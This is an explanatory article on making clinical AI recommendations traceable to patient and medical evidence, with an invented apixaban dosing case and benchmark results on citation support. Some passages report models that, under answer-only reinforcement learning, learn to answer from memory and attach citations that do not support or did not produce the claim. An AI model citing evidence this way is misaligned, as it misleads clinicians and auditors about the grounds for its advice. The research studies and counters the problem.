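# Traceable evidence and reassessment triggers in clinical AI

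## What a clinical AI recommendation contains, and what an auditor would ask of it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. It may warn that two drugs interact, estimate the risk of a stroke, or suggest a diagnosis, a test or a dose. Hospitals have used such software for decades, but the newest kind reads the patient's file and answers in ordinary prose, which is hard to check even though it is easy to read. One proposed remedy is for each recommendation to come with links to the evidence offered for it, a statement of its uncertainty, the conditions under which someone must reassess it, and a stored record from which others could reconstruct it.

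Any clinical AI recommendation draws on two kinds of evidence. Patient evidence is facts about the patient, such as a dated test result, a symptom, a drug taken or a scan report. Medical evidence is general knowledge applied to the patient, such as a guideline, a trial or a drug label. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which sets out a way to assess the risks of medical AI responses, separates them because the same recommendation can carry different risks in different patients. A dose that suits most people may harm someone with weak kidneys, so anyone checking the dose needs both the drug label and the patient's kidney test.

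### From if-then rules to agents

Computerized decision support dates from the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional design, in which software matches a patient's characteristics against a store of clinical knowledge and presents the result to the clinician, who decides. The store consists of if-then rules, such as "if the patient takes drug A and a doctor orders drug B, show a warning." According to *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics*, early developers expected the software eventually to replace the clinician's decision, whereas the modern view leaves clinicians free to overrule it.

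Many rule-based programs could output a trace of their inference on request, an ability that later systems lost. MYCIN, an early program for choosing antibiotics, belonged to this family of "expert systems". *Interval Coded Scoring* explains that the trace let a clinician see which rules the program had applied. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, call such systems intrinsically auditable, since anyone could inspect the rules and follow the path from input to recommendation.

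An open rule can still fail. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert meant to ensure that patients received vaccinations after removal of the spleen. The alert depended on the patient's problem list, and 71% of the patients whose files mentioned the operation did not have it on that list. The medical knowledge in the rule was sound, but the evidence it needed was in a part of the file that it did not check.

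Risk scores are simpler, and a clinician can calculate them by hand. A score such as CHA2DS2-VASc, for patients with atrial fibrillation, gives points for each condition that holds, such as an age above a threshold. The total corresponds to a risk observed in earlier patients. Machine-learned systems replaced hand-written rules with patterns found in data, and Sutton and colleagues noted in 2020 that users had trouble understanding the logic behind the systems' output. Such systems were not yet widely used at that time.

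Readers need four terms to follow what came next. The electronic health record is a patient's computerized file, with notes, test results, drug lists and scan reports. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and write notes. Retrieval is a search that runs before the model answers, finding relevant passages in the health record or a library of guidelines and adding them to the model's input. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that chooses an action, such as requesting a laboratory result, and uses the result to choose the next action until it reaches an answer.

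Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, give the example of an agent asked to optimize a patient's anticoagulation, the treatment that prevents blood clots. The agent can fetch guidelines, assess bleeding risk, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule, which used to take several programs or a person. In the designs Dinc and Ardic favour, a clinician must still approve any high-impact step.

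Some of this software is already in daily use. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a language model with retrieval inside the record system of a European university hospital, where 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it in five months, mostly to find information and write documentation. Vendors are also moving toward supporting clinical decisions. In August 2026, *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reported that Abridge was extending a decision-support agent connected to the patient's chart. Two months later, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported similar interest at Epic, a major supplier of health record software. Both are trade-press accounts of what companies offer or plan, and contain little information about how well the agents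 work.

An agent also leaves a trace, a transcript of its steps and its stated reasons. MYCIN's trace listed the rules that had produced the output, whereas a language model's explanation is more text from the same model. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explanation in a transcript may omit the findings that led to a particular decision.

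### How clinicians review a human decision

Medicine has a routine for examining past decisions. At a morbidity and mortality conference, a department reviews cases that ended in a complication or death and, increasingly, near-misses. The practice goes back to Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital who in the early 20th century recorded individual surgeons' results on cards for public view, despite intense opposition. US residency programs have had to hold such conferences since 1983, according to *Evolving from Morbidity and Mortality to a Case-based Error Reduction Conference* (Chathampally, Cooper and colleagues, 2020).

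In the format they recommend, the presenter shows only the data that the treating clinicians had at each point, pauses at critical moments to ask the audience what they would do next, and reveals the outcome afterwards. Holding back the outcome guards against hindsight bias, since people who know that a patient died tend to find the warning signs obvious. The group then discusses the case and classifies the error as a system problem (such as a poor handoff or equipment failure), a cognitive error (faulty gathering or processing of information), or the result of circumstances that nobody could remedy, such as a rare disease.

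According to Bao and colleagues, the questions for the conference are what was known at each step and why the team did or did not order a test. They give the example of a patient who has pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after gallbladder removal. Doctors may look for an abdominal complication and stop at the first plausible one, but the cause may be a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, which is among the most commonly missed diagnoses. To review the case, clinicians must know which options the team considered and which results changed its assessment.

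Bao and colleagues built an agent, Decision2Care, that records this directly by assigning a probability to every option at each step instead of writing prose. They ran it on 546 stored emergency admissions from a Boston hospital, including one for a patient of this kind. From the history alone, it assigned a probability of 0.89 to gallbladder inflammation, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder, and 0.05 to embolism. The probability of embolism was 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can see both the early mistake and the result that corrected it. The test used only past cases, and the team presents it as grounds for trials in live care.

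Reviewers also want to know what would have changed the plan. Clinicians sometimes state this in advance when they hand over to the next shift, and I-PASS, a widely taught handoff checklist, includes a place for contingencies such as "If the patient develops fever, then…". *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) looked for such statements in a simulation at the University Hospitals of Geneva. Thirty physicians, only two of whom had been trained in handoffs, produced 177 handoffs, and 54% of these contained no contingencies. Some of the omissions may have been reasonable, because the three senior doctors who defined the model handoffs included no contingency for three of the eight cases. But in three cases where the senior doctors did include one, only 27 to 36% of the physicians mentioned any.

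These human methods also have weaknesses. Chathampally and colleagues warn that the health record may be an incomplete or inaccurate account of the care given, and they advise reviewers to speak to the people involved early, before memory fades. In *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming (2023) find no definitive evidence that the conferences achieve their aims, partly because nobody can separate their effect on complication rates from the effects of other changes in a hospital. These methods supply good questions, but it is still unproven that asking them makes patients safer.

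When a clinical AI system makes a recommendation, it has to store whatever reviewers will need later, because they cannot fall back on an interview. A committee can ask a doctor what she was thinking, but a language model's answer to the same question would be new text written after the event, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

### The four parts

The proposal turns the reviewers' questions into things that a recommendation must carry with it.

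- An evidence link is a pointer from one claim in the recommendation to the exact item of patient or medical evidence offered for it.
- Stated uncertainty tells the clinician how likely the recommendation is to be right, or which old or missing fact leaves it in doubt.
- A reassessment trigger is a condition, stated with the recommendation, whose occurrence means that someone must look at the recommendation again.
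- The audit record is what the system stores when it makes the recommendation, so that others can later reconstruct it.

Existing designs provide some of what an auditor would ask for. Alu and Oluwadare describe a system in which every claim can be traced to an identified source and a tamper-evident log records the inputs, retrieved documents and inference steps. The system has no prototype. Decision2Care has working probabilities and a log, but its evidence is mainly the patient's own findings.

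### An example: one dose of apixaban

In this invented example, a woman aged 79 years and 8 months has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke by allowing clots to form in the heart. She weighs 58 kg, and her serum creatinine was 1.4 mg/dL five months ago. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a higher value suggests weaker kidneys. A decision-support system recommends apixaban, a drug that hinders clotting, at 5 mg twice daily.

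The rule for this dose is in the official US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis, the brand name of apixaban, in the revision of April 2025. For atrial fibrillation of the nonvalvular kind, which she has, most patients take 5 mg twice daily. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice daily when at least two of these hold:

- age 80 years or over;
- body weight 60 kg or less;
- serum creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more.

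She meets one, her weight, so 5 mg is the labelled dose.

The recommendation is correct by a narrow margin. In four months she turns 80 and will meet two criteria, which halves the dose even if her health has not changed. A creatinine of 1.5 would have the same effect immediately, and her result is five months old, so her level may already be that high. Under the label, a 5 mg dose is also halved if the patient starts taking certain drugs that raise the level of apixaban in the blood, such as ketoconazole, itraconazole or ritonavir. Too much apixaban adds to the risk of bleeding, which the label warns can be fatal, and too little leaves her less protected against a stroke.

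The answer also depends on whose label the system reads. The European label, the EMA's *Summary of Product Characteristics*, contains the same two-of-three rule but adds another: patients with atrial fibrillation whose creatinine clearance is 15 to 29 mL/min should receive 2.5 mg twice daily. Creatinine clearance estimates how fast the kidneys filter the blood. The usual Cockcroft-Gault formula gives, for her,

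(140 − 79) × 58 × 0.85 ÷ (72 × 1.4) ≈ 29.8 mL/min,

which is on the very edge of that range. A system that followed the European label might well recommend the lower dose for the same woman on the same facts. The recommendation of 5 mg follows the US label, and a link that said only "drug label" would hide the difference.

| | Bare output | Four-part version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Apixaban 5 mg twice daily | Apixaban 5 mg twice daily |
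| Evidence links | None | Date of birth (79 years 8 months); weight 58 kg; creatinine 1.4 mg/dL, five months old; diagnosis of nonvalvular atrial fibrillation; US label, section 2.1, April 2025 |
| Stated uncertainty | None | She meets one criterion on the stored values. The creatinine is old and just below the cut-off, so she may already meet two |
| Reassessment triggers | None | Her 80th birthday, in four months; a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more; a new prescription for a drug such as ketoconazole or ritonavir |
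| Audit record | None | Date and time, system version, the patient values and label text that the system used, its output, the clinician's decision |

The longer version has drawbacks. Each trigger could add an alert, and Sutton and colleagues describe alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many unimportant alerts begin to dismiss all of them. A link can also lead to a genuine document that does not establish the claim. But the extra lines could be useful as early as the day of the prescription, because a doctor who sees that the creatinine result is five months old can order a new test before choosing the dose.

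Suppose the woman is admitted to hospital seven months later with a serious bleed. She is now 80 and still taking 5 mg twice daily, which is too high by the label. With only the bare output, a reviewer cannot tell whether the software misread her age or gave sound advice that nobody revisited. The four-part version would show that the dose was right for the stored values and that the trigger set for her 80th birthday came due three months before the bleed. The reviewer could then leave the dosing logic alone and find out who should have received the trigger, and whether anyone did.

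## What counts as tracing a recommendation to its evidence

A link to section 2.1 of the US label lets a reviewer check the apixaban dose, provided that the patient's age, weight and creatinine are there to compare with it. A recommendation has traceable evidence attribution when the system supplies, for the claims on which the recommendation depends:

- links to the exact items of patient evidence;
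- links to the exact items of medical evidence;
- the step that joins the two, in a form that another person can check.

An exact link leads to the dated result in the patient's record or the relevant passage in a guideline, not just to the whole record or a 200-page document. A single claim may need only one kind of link (the patient's weight, for example, comes from her record alone), but the recommendation as a whole needs both.

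The nearest formal standard comes from research on computer-generated text. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) defines a statement *s* as "attributable to identified sources" if the system provides with it some parts *P* of a body of documents or data, and an ordinary reader, interpreting *s* at a stated time, would affirm with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". *P* may have several parts, and the reader may do arithmetic on them. The ordinary reader is an idealization, but trained raters reached moderate to high agreement when applying the test to conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables.

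The time a claim refers to matters in medicine. Under this standard, nobody can judge "George Harrison was 25 years old", because the sentence does not fix a date, but "George Harrison was 25 when his first album came out" can be compared with a source. Similarly, "her creatinine is 1.4" has to become "her creatinine was 1.4 five months ago" before anyone can check it against a laboratory report. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to separate measures, but a clinician has to judge that too.

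### What people confuse it with

Provenance is where a piece of data came from. Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, mention W3C PROV, a standard vocabulary for describing how items and activities contribute to derived information. Good provenance would trace the creatinine value of 1.4 back to a blood sample, a date and a laboratory, but it would not show why that value is a reason for a 5 mg dose. Medical evidence has provenance too. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes SCEPTER, a program that drops any recommendation it cannot trace to at least one extracted claim and one publication. That chain runs from recommendation to claim to paper and does not include patient data.

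An explanation of a model's inner workings describes which components produced an output. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) swapped internal signals between two runs of a small language model to find the components that affect whether it adds a citation. One of the tests below requires such work, but a doctor can check whether 5 mg is right by comparing the patient's values with the label, without examining the model's layers.

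The word "traceability" often has a wider meaning: documenting how developers built a tool and how hospitals run it. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a guideline that 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on, uses the word in this sense. It lists six recommendations under traceability: risk management, documentation, quality control of inputs and outputs, periodic auditing and updating, logging, and governance. A hospital could follow all six while using a tool that outputs "5 mg twice daily" without showing any evidence. The logging recommendation comes closest to attribution, since it means recording the data used, the predictions and the clinical decisions.

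Official documents follow the wider usage. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that international guidance advises traceability across development stages and that EU rules require it throughout a system's lifecycle. Some writers also merge traceability with explainability. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) lists "traceability and explainability" as a single requirement. When a supplier calls a product traceable, the buyer should therefore ask which meaning the supplier intends.

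An activity log records what happened and when. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for governing clinical AI agents, divides each log entry into an envelope, which establishes that the entry is authentic and in the right order, and a payload, which an auditor reads. Even with a perfect envelope, an entry might show only that the system recommended 5 mg at 10:42. ClinGuard's payload also has separate fields for pointers to the patient's data and for items of medical evidence, including their strength and applicability, so a log can store attribution if its designers include fields for it.

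### The step between the patient and the rule

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin introduced terms for the joining step in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Logicians usually divide an argument into premises and a conclusion, but Toulmin divided it into six parts. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains these parts through Toulmin's example of a man named Harry. The apixaban recommendation can be laid out the same way.

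| Part | Toulmin's example | Apixaban |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | She should take 5 mg twice daily |
| Data | Harry was born in Bermuda | She has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, is 79 years 8 months old and weighs 58 kg; her creatinine was 1.4 mg/dL five months ago |
| Warrant (the rule that leads from data to claim) | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | A patient with this condition who meets fewer than two of the three criteria generally takes 5 mg twice daily |
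| Backing (why the rule holds) | Statutes and other legal provisions | US label, section 2.1, April 2025 |
| Qualifier (how firmly the claim follows) | Presumably | Presumably, as the creatinine is old and just below the cut-off |
| Rebuttal (exceptions) | His parents were aliens, or he has become a naturalized American | She takes a drug such as ketoconazole or ritonavir |

Patient links lead to the data, and medical links lead to the backing. The step that joins them is the warrant and its application, which here means counting the criteria she meets. A system could provide both kinds of link without showing this count, so a miscount could go unnoticed.

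Separating the parts lets people say exactly where they disagree. *GroundWork* (2026), which applies Toulmin's scheme to reasoning with language models, points out that a user may accept the evidence but question the warrant. In this case, a new creatinine of 1.6 would change the data. A doctor in Paris would object to the backing, because the European label has an extra rule about creatinine clearance. A prescription for ritonavir would make the patient an exception to the general rule without changing the rule or the data.

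Toulmin also distinguished a fact that supports a claim from one that rules out an exception. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British, and the fact that his parents were not aliens helps to confirm it. The patient's drug list could likewise rule out an exception, because 5 mg is right only if she takes none of the interacting drugs. The four-part version of her recommendation does not link to that list, so a reviewer could follow every link, find every value correct, and still not know whether the dose was safe.

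Diagnosis is harder to lay out than dosing because competent doctors may well disagree about a disease mechanism, while they should agree about whether 58 is less than 60. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) trains language models to produce diagnoses in Toulmin's form, where the warrant is the disease mechanism that connects the findings to a diagnosis and the rebuttal deals with rival diagnoses.

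### Five tests for a link

A link can be present and worthless. These tests separate the ways in which it can fail.

1. **Existence:** the cited item exists, and the system copied it correctly.
2. **Support:** the linked evidence, read by itself, is enough to establish the claim.
3. **Applicability:** the evidence applies to this patient now.
4. **Completeness:** the recommendation leaves out nothing material that points the other way.
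5. **Faithfulness:** the cited evidence is what led the system to its output.

A computer can almost entirely check whether a cited item exists by looking it up and comparing the values. Das and colleagues did this for 33,867 explanations that their program had generated from the stored records of 11,289 patients. All 203,202 scores in the explanations matched the results the program had taken them from. Das and colleagues add that such checks establish that the output is structurally sound, but not that it is clinically valid.

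Rashkin and colleagues' standard measures whether the linked passage supports each claim. Software can estimate this by comparing the two, but the estimate is a proxy for a reader's judgement, and a reader has to know the field to judge a laboratory report or a dosing table.

Checking applicability requires a clinician, though software can help. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines applicability as consistency between the case and the conditions under which the evidence applies, and does not accept a guideline citation as proof of it. The study's reviewers considered the patient's age, symptoms, other illnesses and drugs, as well as the specimen type, unit, threshold, country and document version. A program can compare ages, units and dates, but a clinician has to judge whether a frail patient with three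 other diseases resembles the people in a trial.

A model can answer questions about a guideline correctly and still fail to apply it to a case. Zhao and colleagues tested ten language models on Chinese-language material, and each correctly answered at least 311 of 319 questions about guideline content. When the models interpreted 365 real laboratory reports, they earned an average of 37% of the points for applying the relevant rule to the case. The two tests differed too much in format for difficulty applying the rules to explain the whole gap. The doctors who graded a sample of the answers agreed least on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly, with kappa values from 0.48 to 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

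Completeness is the hardest test to finish, because someone must look for evidence that the system did not cite. A program can search for known problems, such as an interacting drug, but a clinician must decide which evidence matters for the patient. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Reasoning* (Marcos, Tzavellos and Nanda) illustrates this with the weight-loss drug semaglutide. A trial found a mean weight loss of 14.9%, and later safety reports raised a disputed possibility of psychiatric harm. In the illustration, which is not validated or offered as clinical advice, the same evidence leads to a prescription for a patient with obesity alone but not for one who also has a history of depression. If a system cited only the trial for the second patient, the link might pass the tests of existence, support and applicability, but the recommendation would still omit the possible psychiatric harm, which mattered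 most for that patient.

Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model, such as removing or altering the cited passage to see whether the output changes, because a model can produce identical text from a document or from memory. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use "post-rationalization" for citations that merely fit what the model would have answered anyway, and found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were unfaithful.

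Rule-based software can pass this test because of how it is built. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) describes a program that sorts genetic variants and records which rules it evaluated, the values involved, whether each condition held and which rule fired. As in MYCIN, the record consists of the actual steps that produced the result, though the rule that fired may still be a bad one.

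### Hard cases

**A correct citation for a remembered answer.** Suppose the system outputs 5 mg because that is the usual dose in its training text, and then attaches the US label. van Dort and Heuss describe the same problem with a question about drug interactions, and call such a citation correct but unfaithful. The dose is right for this patient and the label supports it, so a doctor who checks the link is not misled. But if the next patient is a woman of 81 who also weighs 58 kg, the system may output 5 mg again with the same link, although the label requires 2.5 mg for her. A doctor who reads the label will catch the error through the support test, but one who stopped checking after twenty good links will miss it. Faithfulness therefore matters most where people check only a sample of the recommendations and trust the rest.

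At 6 a.m. a patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is 6.6 g/dL. She receives two units of blood by noon. At 1 p.m. the system recommends a transfusion, with links to the morning result and to a guideline that sets the threshold at 7 g/dL. The system copied the result correctly, and 6.6 is below the threshold, but the link fails on applicability because the transfusion has since changed her haemoglobin level. A program that rejects results more than a day old would flag the five-month-old creatinine result but miss this one. To catch it, the program needs clinicians to list the events that make each kind of result obsolete.

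A system might advise stopping antibiotics because there are "no bacteria in the blood" when nobody took a blood culture. A strict existence test would reject this claim because there is no result to link to. The system can at most link to a search, such as "no blood culture on file from 1 to 4 March". That search shows only that the file contains no result, which is much weaker evidence than a negative culture and doesn't rule out a culture at another hospital. Zhao and colleagues count the use of untested values as a safety-critical error.

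Das and colleagues distinguish findings that nobody recorded, findings recorded only in part, and recorded findings that do not point to the disease. When they merged all three into one "missing" category, the recommended actions changed in 20 of 90 explanations, and ten calls for urgent review disappeared. The experiment used 30 stored records and did not establish which actions would have been better for the patients.

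An emergency doctor writes "COPD?", meaning a possible chronic lung disease. The next doctor copies the entry without the question mark, and four more notes repeat it. A system then states that the patient has COPD and links to those five notes. The claim meets the standard of Rashkin and colleagues, which sets source quality aside, because "According to the notes, she has COPD" is true. But all five notes repeat one guess. Provenance helps here because software can find where the copied text first appeared and link to that note. If the record also contains a normal breathing test, the recommendation fails on completeness. If it contains no breathing test, the clinician can at least see that the first doctor was unsure of the diagnosis.

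In a simple risk score such as CHA2DS2-VASc, each point can link to a diagnosis or a date of birth. Now suppose a machine-learned model combines 400 weakly predictive readings and gives a patient a 23% risk of deteriorating within a day. Each reading can also have a link, but no single reading supports the 23% figure, and no one could derive it from all 400 without running the model. Item-by-item links therefore can't meet the support test for this kind of score.

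A recommendation can still link to the score as a whole. Toulmin allowed for this because, as Verheij explains, warrants can rest on statistics as well as statutes. The score is the datum, the warrant is that about 23% of patients with such a score have deteriorated, and the backing is the study that measured this. A clinician can then ask whether the study included patients like this one, and whether she knows something that was not among the model's inputs. But she still cannot see which readings mattered. If a mistyped blood pressure had raised the estimated risk from 8% to 23%, the links would take her to 400 readings without identifying the wrong one, and she would learn its effect only if someone reran the model with the correct value.

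## How systems attach evidence, and how often it supports the claim

Links to single pieces of evidence suit a recommendation that makes separate claims, such as "she weighs 58 kg" or "the usual dose is 5 mg twice daily". Some systems attach evidence while writing, by copying a passage or citing a numbered sentence, and others search for it afterwards. Rule-based programs derive the claim from the evidence. Developers can also train a language model to cite passages that support its claims. Nearly all tests of these methods measure whether the evidence supports the claim. A supported claim may still be wrong, because guidelines go out of date and patient records contain mistakes.

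### Guidelines and research as evidence

The most direct method is to have the model quote its sources. A search finds the guideline sections relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer from them. After each claim, it adds the section's identifier and a short passage copied from that section. A clinician can then read the claim and the quote together without opening the guideline.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on this task with four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A language model wrote the 222 questions, three for each of 74 guideline subsections: one asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the options with a patient. Every model received the same retrieved sections, so the differences between them come from the answering and not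 from the search. The team put each sentence that made a clinical claim through three checks:

1. A citation covers the claim.
2. The quote appears word for word in the cited section, apart from formatting and marked omissions.
3. The quotes fully support the claim.

A program can do the second check by comparing text. For the third, the team used a language model as a judge and gave it only the question, the claim and the quotes. The table shows the percentage of claims that remained after each check for seven of the models.

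| Model | Cited | Quoted verbatim | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 |

The best four models fully supported 72 to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately for nearly every claim but fully supported little more than a third of them, usually because the claim contained a detail that the quote lacked. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin in pregnancy from 12 weeks. The quote supported the aspirin and the dose but gave no starting week. The week may be right, but a clinician cannot confirm it from the quote. Less often, a model made a recommendation sound stronger than it was in the guideline, or extended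 advice for one group of patients to everyone.

Quotes are less likely to fully support long sentences because those sentences contain more details, and Claude Opus 5 writes many long sentences. Length does not explain the whole gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. Among cited claims of under 25 words, the quotes fully supported 59% of Claude Opus 5's and 81% of GPT-5.4's.

Most of the missing evidence was in the sections the models had already received. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model search those sections for better quotes, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were supported rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The second figure is probably too high, because the team confirmed that the new quotes were verbatim but did not have the judge check whether they fully supported the claims.

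The models gave stronger evidence when the prompt asked for a passage that supports every point of the claim, rather than just a short passage. With the new prompt, Claude Opus 5 reached 54.0% and GPT-5 mini 88.6%, and quotes were about a quarter longer on average across the models. A hospital comparing such tools needs to test the whole product, because the same model can do much better or worse with a different prompt.

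These conditions were favourable because each question came from a guideline passage that answered it. The results still look better than those of SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of the web sources that models cited for medical questions. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, at least half of a model's responses in that audit were not fully supported. The two tests differ too much for this comparison to show progress.

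Reinforcement learning can make a model's citations worse. In this kind of training, a model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If only the final answer is scored, a model can learn to answer from memory and attach whatever it has retrieved. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) measured this in a small model that searches guidelines, drug information and research abstracts. On 800 exam-type questions, 16.5% of the model's claims initially had no citation or had one that did not support them. Rewarding correct answers alone raised accuracy on four medical benchmarks from 69.6% to 74.6%, but also raised the share of badly cited claims to 31.8%.

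Their remedy is to give credit for a correct answer only when the citations hold up. For each claim, a separate language model estimates the probability that the best of its cited passages establishes it. If every claim scores above 0.7, the support score *S* is the average of these probabilities. If any claim falls short, *S* is −0.5. The reward is then

*A* × *G* + 0.5 × *S* + smaller terms for the quality and number of searches,

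where *A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *G* is 1 if *S* is positive and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the smaller terms, a correct answer whose claims average 0.9 earns 1 + 0.45 = 1.45, while a correct answer with one unsupported claim earns −0.25. One bad citation cancels the credit for the answer, so the model cannot make up for it with several good ones.

With this reward, the share of badly cited claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. When the team removed *G* and kept the rest, the share was 12.8%, so the all-or-nothing condition accounted for much of the reduction. Chen and colleagues call the property they reward "faithfulness", but they acknowledge that the method can enforce only support. Still, replacing the retrieved passages with irrelevant text lowered this model's accuracy by 17 points, compared with 5 for the model trained on answers alone, which suggests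 that it relied more on the retrieved text. The questions involved no patient records, and the team has not tested the method on very large models.

### Patient records as evidence

A patient's file is harder to cite than a guideline because many people write in it, often in abbreviations, and it may cover years. One way to simplify this is to number the sentences of a note and have the model cite the numbers. This avoids copying errors, and a program can confirm that each cited sentence exists.

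ArchEHR-QA, a test from the US National Library of Medicine, uses this method. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) matched questions from a public health forum to de-identified hospital notes in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, and clinicians helped label each sentence as essential, supplementary or irrelevant to the answer. In one case, someone asks why surgeons operated on their 59-year-old father. Sentence 1 of the note records a ruptured aortic aneurysm, sentence 2 describes the emergency repair, and sentence 3 mentions two cardiac arrests during the operation. A system cited all three sentences but wrote that the surgeons operated to save the man's life after he had arrested twice during the operation. Sentence 3 records the arrests, but they cannot be the reason for an operation that had already begun. The clinician's reference answer contains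 a similar mistake.

The test scores systems by F1, which combines precision (the share of cited sentences that are essential) and recall (the share of essential sentences that the system cited) and is high only when both are high. In the first trials, on 100 cases, the best of three freely available models reached an F1 of 51.8%. Models did best when they wrote the answer before adding citations. They did worst when a simple similarity search chose the sentences beforehand, probably because the search missed sentences the answer needed.

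Research teams competed on 47 new cases in 2026. The system described in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) came third at finding the essential sentences, with an F1 of 62.9%. It drafts several answers with citations, uses the drafts to classify every sentence in the note, and combines seven such runs by voting. It found 67% of the essential sentences. Of the sentences it chose, 59% were essential, 15% were supplementary, and about a quarter were irrelevant.

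*Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Irankhah and Fodeh, 2026), whose system scored 61.9%, compared two voting rules on 20 practice cases. Requiring a majority of votes for each sentence gave 73% precision and 42% recall, while requiring only one vote gave 65% precision and 64% recall. The majority rule makes the links more accurate but leaves out more than half of the essential sentences, and a clinician who sees only the links can't tell that anything is missing.

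Software did better when it received a clinician's finished answer and only had to link each of its sentences to the note. The two systems scored 79.8% and 80.4% on 147 cases. Finding evidence for a known claim seems to be easier than deciding which evidence a question needs. People also find the second task hard. Clinicians agreed with 77% of the dataset's 3,450 sentence labels when they first reviewed them, so a perfect score would partly mean matching one group's opinion.

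Those cases use short excerpts, averaging about 26 sentences in the original dataset. For records that span years, *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) first trains a predictor on patients whose outcomes are known. The predictor selects the passages that contribute most to a prediction, such as a child's risk of ADHD. A language model then has to quote each passage, give its identifier and explain why it matters, and a program compares the quotes with the record.

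Li and colleagues tested whether each explanation passed all 22 checks. An explanation had to give five reasons, and each reason needed a real identifier, an accurate quote, reasoning that follows from the quote, and no added facts. The explanation's summary had to pass two more checks. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed when GPT-4o mini wrote them. A token is a word or part of a word.

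| Prediction | Average record, in tokens | Model reads the whole record | Ordinary retrieval | EviGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 14,000 | 23.1 | 32.0 | 64.6 |
| Autism | 101,000 | 17.8 | 55.8 | 68.3 |
| ADHD | 108,000 | 8.2 | 68.7 | 60.8 |

EviGen did best in 11 of 12 comparisons across four models, and the exception is in the ADHD row. The test is strict, because a model that gets 94% of quotes right will get five in a row right only about 73% of the time if its errors are independent. Even so, accurate quoting was much rarer here than in the guideline test. Clinical shorthand is one likely reason, though the models were also older.

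An accurate quote can also accompany a wrong prediction. Given one child who later received an ADHD diagnosis and one who did not, EviGen ranked the first as higher risk about 70% of the time. In a pilot, six of seven medical students preferred EviGen's explanations to the alternatives, but they could not see the underlying records and had to assume that the quotes were genuine.

Other systems let the model write freely and check the text afterwards. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) splits a hospital summary into single statements and does the same to the patient's notes. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts from the notes, and a language model labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. In one example, the summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube, but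 the notes gave a procedure as the reason. VeriFact marked the statement as not supported.

The team tested VeriFact on summaries for 100 intensive care patients, which yielded 13,290 statements. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling them, with three clinicians per statement, and other physicians settled disagreements. For summaries written by a language model, VeriFact's best settings agreed with the final labels on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single-fact statements. Clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the single-fact statements.

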